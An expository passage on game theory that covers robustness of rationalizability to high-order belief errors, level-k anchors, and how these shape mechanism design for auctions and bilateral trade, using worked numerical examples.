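A different anchor can completely change what a player expects her opponent to do. Predictions can also depend on much smaller errors, in beliefs so far up the hierarchy that nobody could check them. In *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements*, Weinstein and Yildiz (2007) proved that any rationalizable action of a type is the only rationalizable action for some other type with almost the same beliefs up to a high order. It remains the only one if we change the new type's beliefs slightly again.

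The theorem needs a rich set of possible payoffs. In *On the structure of rationalizability for arbitrary spaces of uncertainty*, Penta (2013) explains that this essentially means relaxing all common-knowledge assumptions about payoffs, which he considers an unnecessarily demanding test in many settings.

Type 50 in Gossner and Veiel's example, who can reasonably choose only b, is a type of this kind. The same construction works for the two friends who want to meet. If a level-0 friend has a payoff that sends him to the café whatever the other does, and each higher type is certain of facing the type just below, then type 50 can reasonably go only to the café. If level 0's payoff sends him to the park instead, type 50 can reasonably go only to the park. A friend with common belief in the ordinary payoffs shares the first 49 orders of belief with both versions of type 50, but can reasonably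 go to either place.

This matters to anyone who fixes one type space and then selects among its rationalizable outcomes, for example by assuming that players reach the equilibrium with the highest payoffs. According to Weinstein and Yildiz, the only predictions that survive small errors in the type space are those that hold for all rationalizable strategies, and the theorist could have made those without the selection. A unique prediction is not necessarily more robust. In the type space with the café-loving level 0, elimination leaves one answer for everybody, but only because of a belief at the fiftieth order. Theorists can instead report every rationalizable action for the beliefs they are confident about, or defend the high-order beliefs that narrow those actions down. Heifetz and Kets show that Weinstein and Yildiz's theorem no longer holds if players may doubt that everyone can reason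 without limit.

The theorem does not apply directly to the lifted game, because everyone there knows that a player's payoffs are either the original ones or constant, so the set of possible payoffs is not rich. The friends' example needed a level-0 player with payoffs of his own.

Liu and Ziegler contrast their test with this local kind of robustness, and the running game illustrates the difference. Elimination there leaves only U and l, and anyone whose beliefs are close enough to common belief in the original payoffs must also choose U or l. But a type-1 player's beliefs are not close, because she is certain that her opponent is naive, which is already an error at the first order. With the anchor (D, r), she chooses D.

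### What this means for auctions and other rules

Economists call the rules of an auction, a vote or a market a mechanism. A new mechanism creates a game that nobody has played before, and level-k models are meant to apply to such games. It is therefore useful for designers to know which predictions depend on the anchor.

Liu and Ziegler use Proposition 3 to argue for simple mechanisms. If the outcome should not depend on the participants' levels or on the anchor, the designer can assume that participants are rational but not that they reason about each other. Either each participant must have only one undominated action, or every combination of undominated actions must lead to an acceptable result. Liu and Ziegler make this argument in general terms and do not analyze any particular mechanism.

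In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Bidding one's true value is never worse than any other bid, but it is not always strictly better. Suppose a painting is worth 10 to one bidder and 12 to her rival. If she is certain that he will bid 3, a bid of 15 is as good for her as a bid of 10, so Proposition 3 does not exclude it. If he then bids 12, she wins, pays 12 and loses 2, and the painting goes to the person who values it less. The designer could prevent this by adding a small chance that a bidder faces a randomly drawn price instead of her rival's bid, and buys if her own bid is higher. Any bid other than her true value would then lower her average payoff, whatever she expected him to bid.

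A designer who is confident about the anchor can go further and try to make money from participants' mistaken beliefs. Suppose people report whether they value something highly, and only one in five does. The designer adds a side bet that pays a participant 3 if the other person reports a high value and costs her 2 otherwise. A level-1 participant who thinks others report at random expects to gain 0.5 from the bet. If people report truthfully, she loses 1 on average, and the designer can spend that money elsewhere.

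Such money would be useful in bilateral trade, where one buyer and one seller each know only their own value. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that, under fairly general conditions, no voluntary mechanism can make them trade in equilibrium whenever both could gain, unless someone adds outside money. Vincent Crawford's *Efficient mechanisms for level-k bilateral trading* (2021) and Terri Kneeland's *Mechanism design with level-k types* (2022) study bilateral trade with level-k traders instead of equilibrium ones. Any design that relies on traders' mistaken beliefs needs the right model of those beliefs, including the anchor.

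The side bet also works only at level 1. A level-2 participant expects truthful reports from level 1, so she sees that the bet loses money and refuses it. This helps to explain a result from de Clippel, Saran and Serrano's 2019 paper, which they report in *Continuous Level-k Mechanism Design* (2021). Designers can implement essentially the same social choice functions whether people have bounded depth of reasoning or rational expectations. A social choice function specifies the desired outcome for each combination of the participants' private information. If a mechanism has to work for both levels 1 and 2, a level-2 participant expects level-1 opponents to behave as the designer intends, so her incentives are the same as in equilibrium. A mechanism that exploits level 1's mistakes would therefore fail at level 2.

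A level-1 participant still has to behave as intended, and her beliefs about what others will do come entirely from the anchor. If level 0 reports truthfully, she has the same incentives as in equilibrium, but if level 0 reports at random, she may not. Liu and Ziegler ask for a mechanism that works under every anchor.

In their 2021 paper, de Clippel and colleagues allow for small mistakes in the designer's model. If participants play an equilibrium, requiring the mechanism to keep working despite such mistakes is very demanding. With level-k participants, this requirement adds almost no further restrictions. The friends' example suggests that this is because a level-k choice depends on only k steps of reasoning from the anchor, so changing beliefs beyond those steps has no effect. The designer is still not protected against a wrong anchor, because the reasoning starts from it.

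Relying on rationality alone can leave gains from trade unrealized. The simplest rule for bilateral trade is a fixed price that each side accepts or refuses. At a price of 5, a buyer with a value of 4 and a seller with a cost of 1 do not trade, although trade would create a gain of 3. A designer with good records of how newcomers behaved in similar markets may reasonably use an anchor to capture some of these gains. Without such records, losing these trades is probably a better risk than using a mechanism that depends on a guess about level 0.
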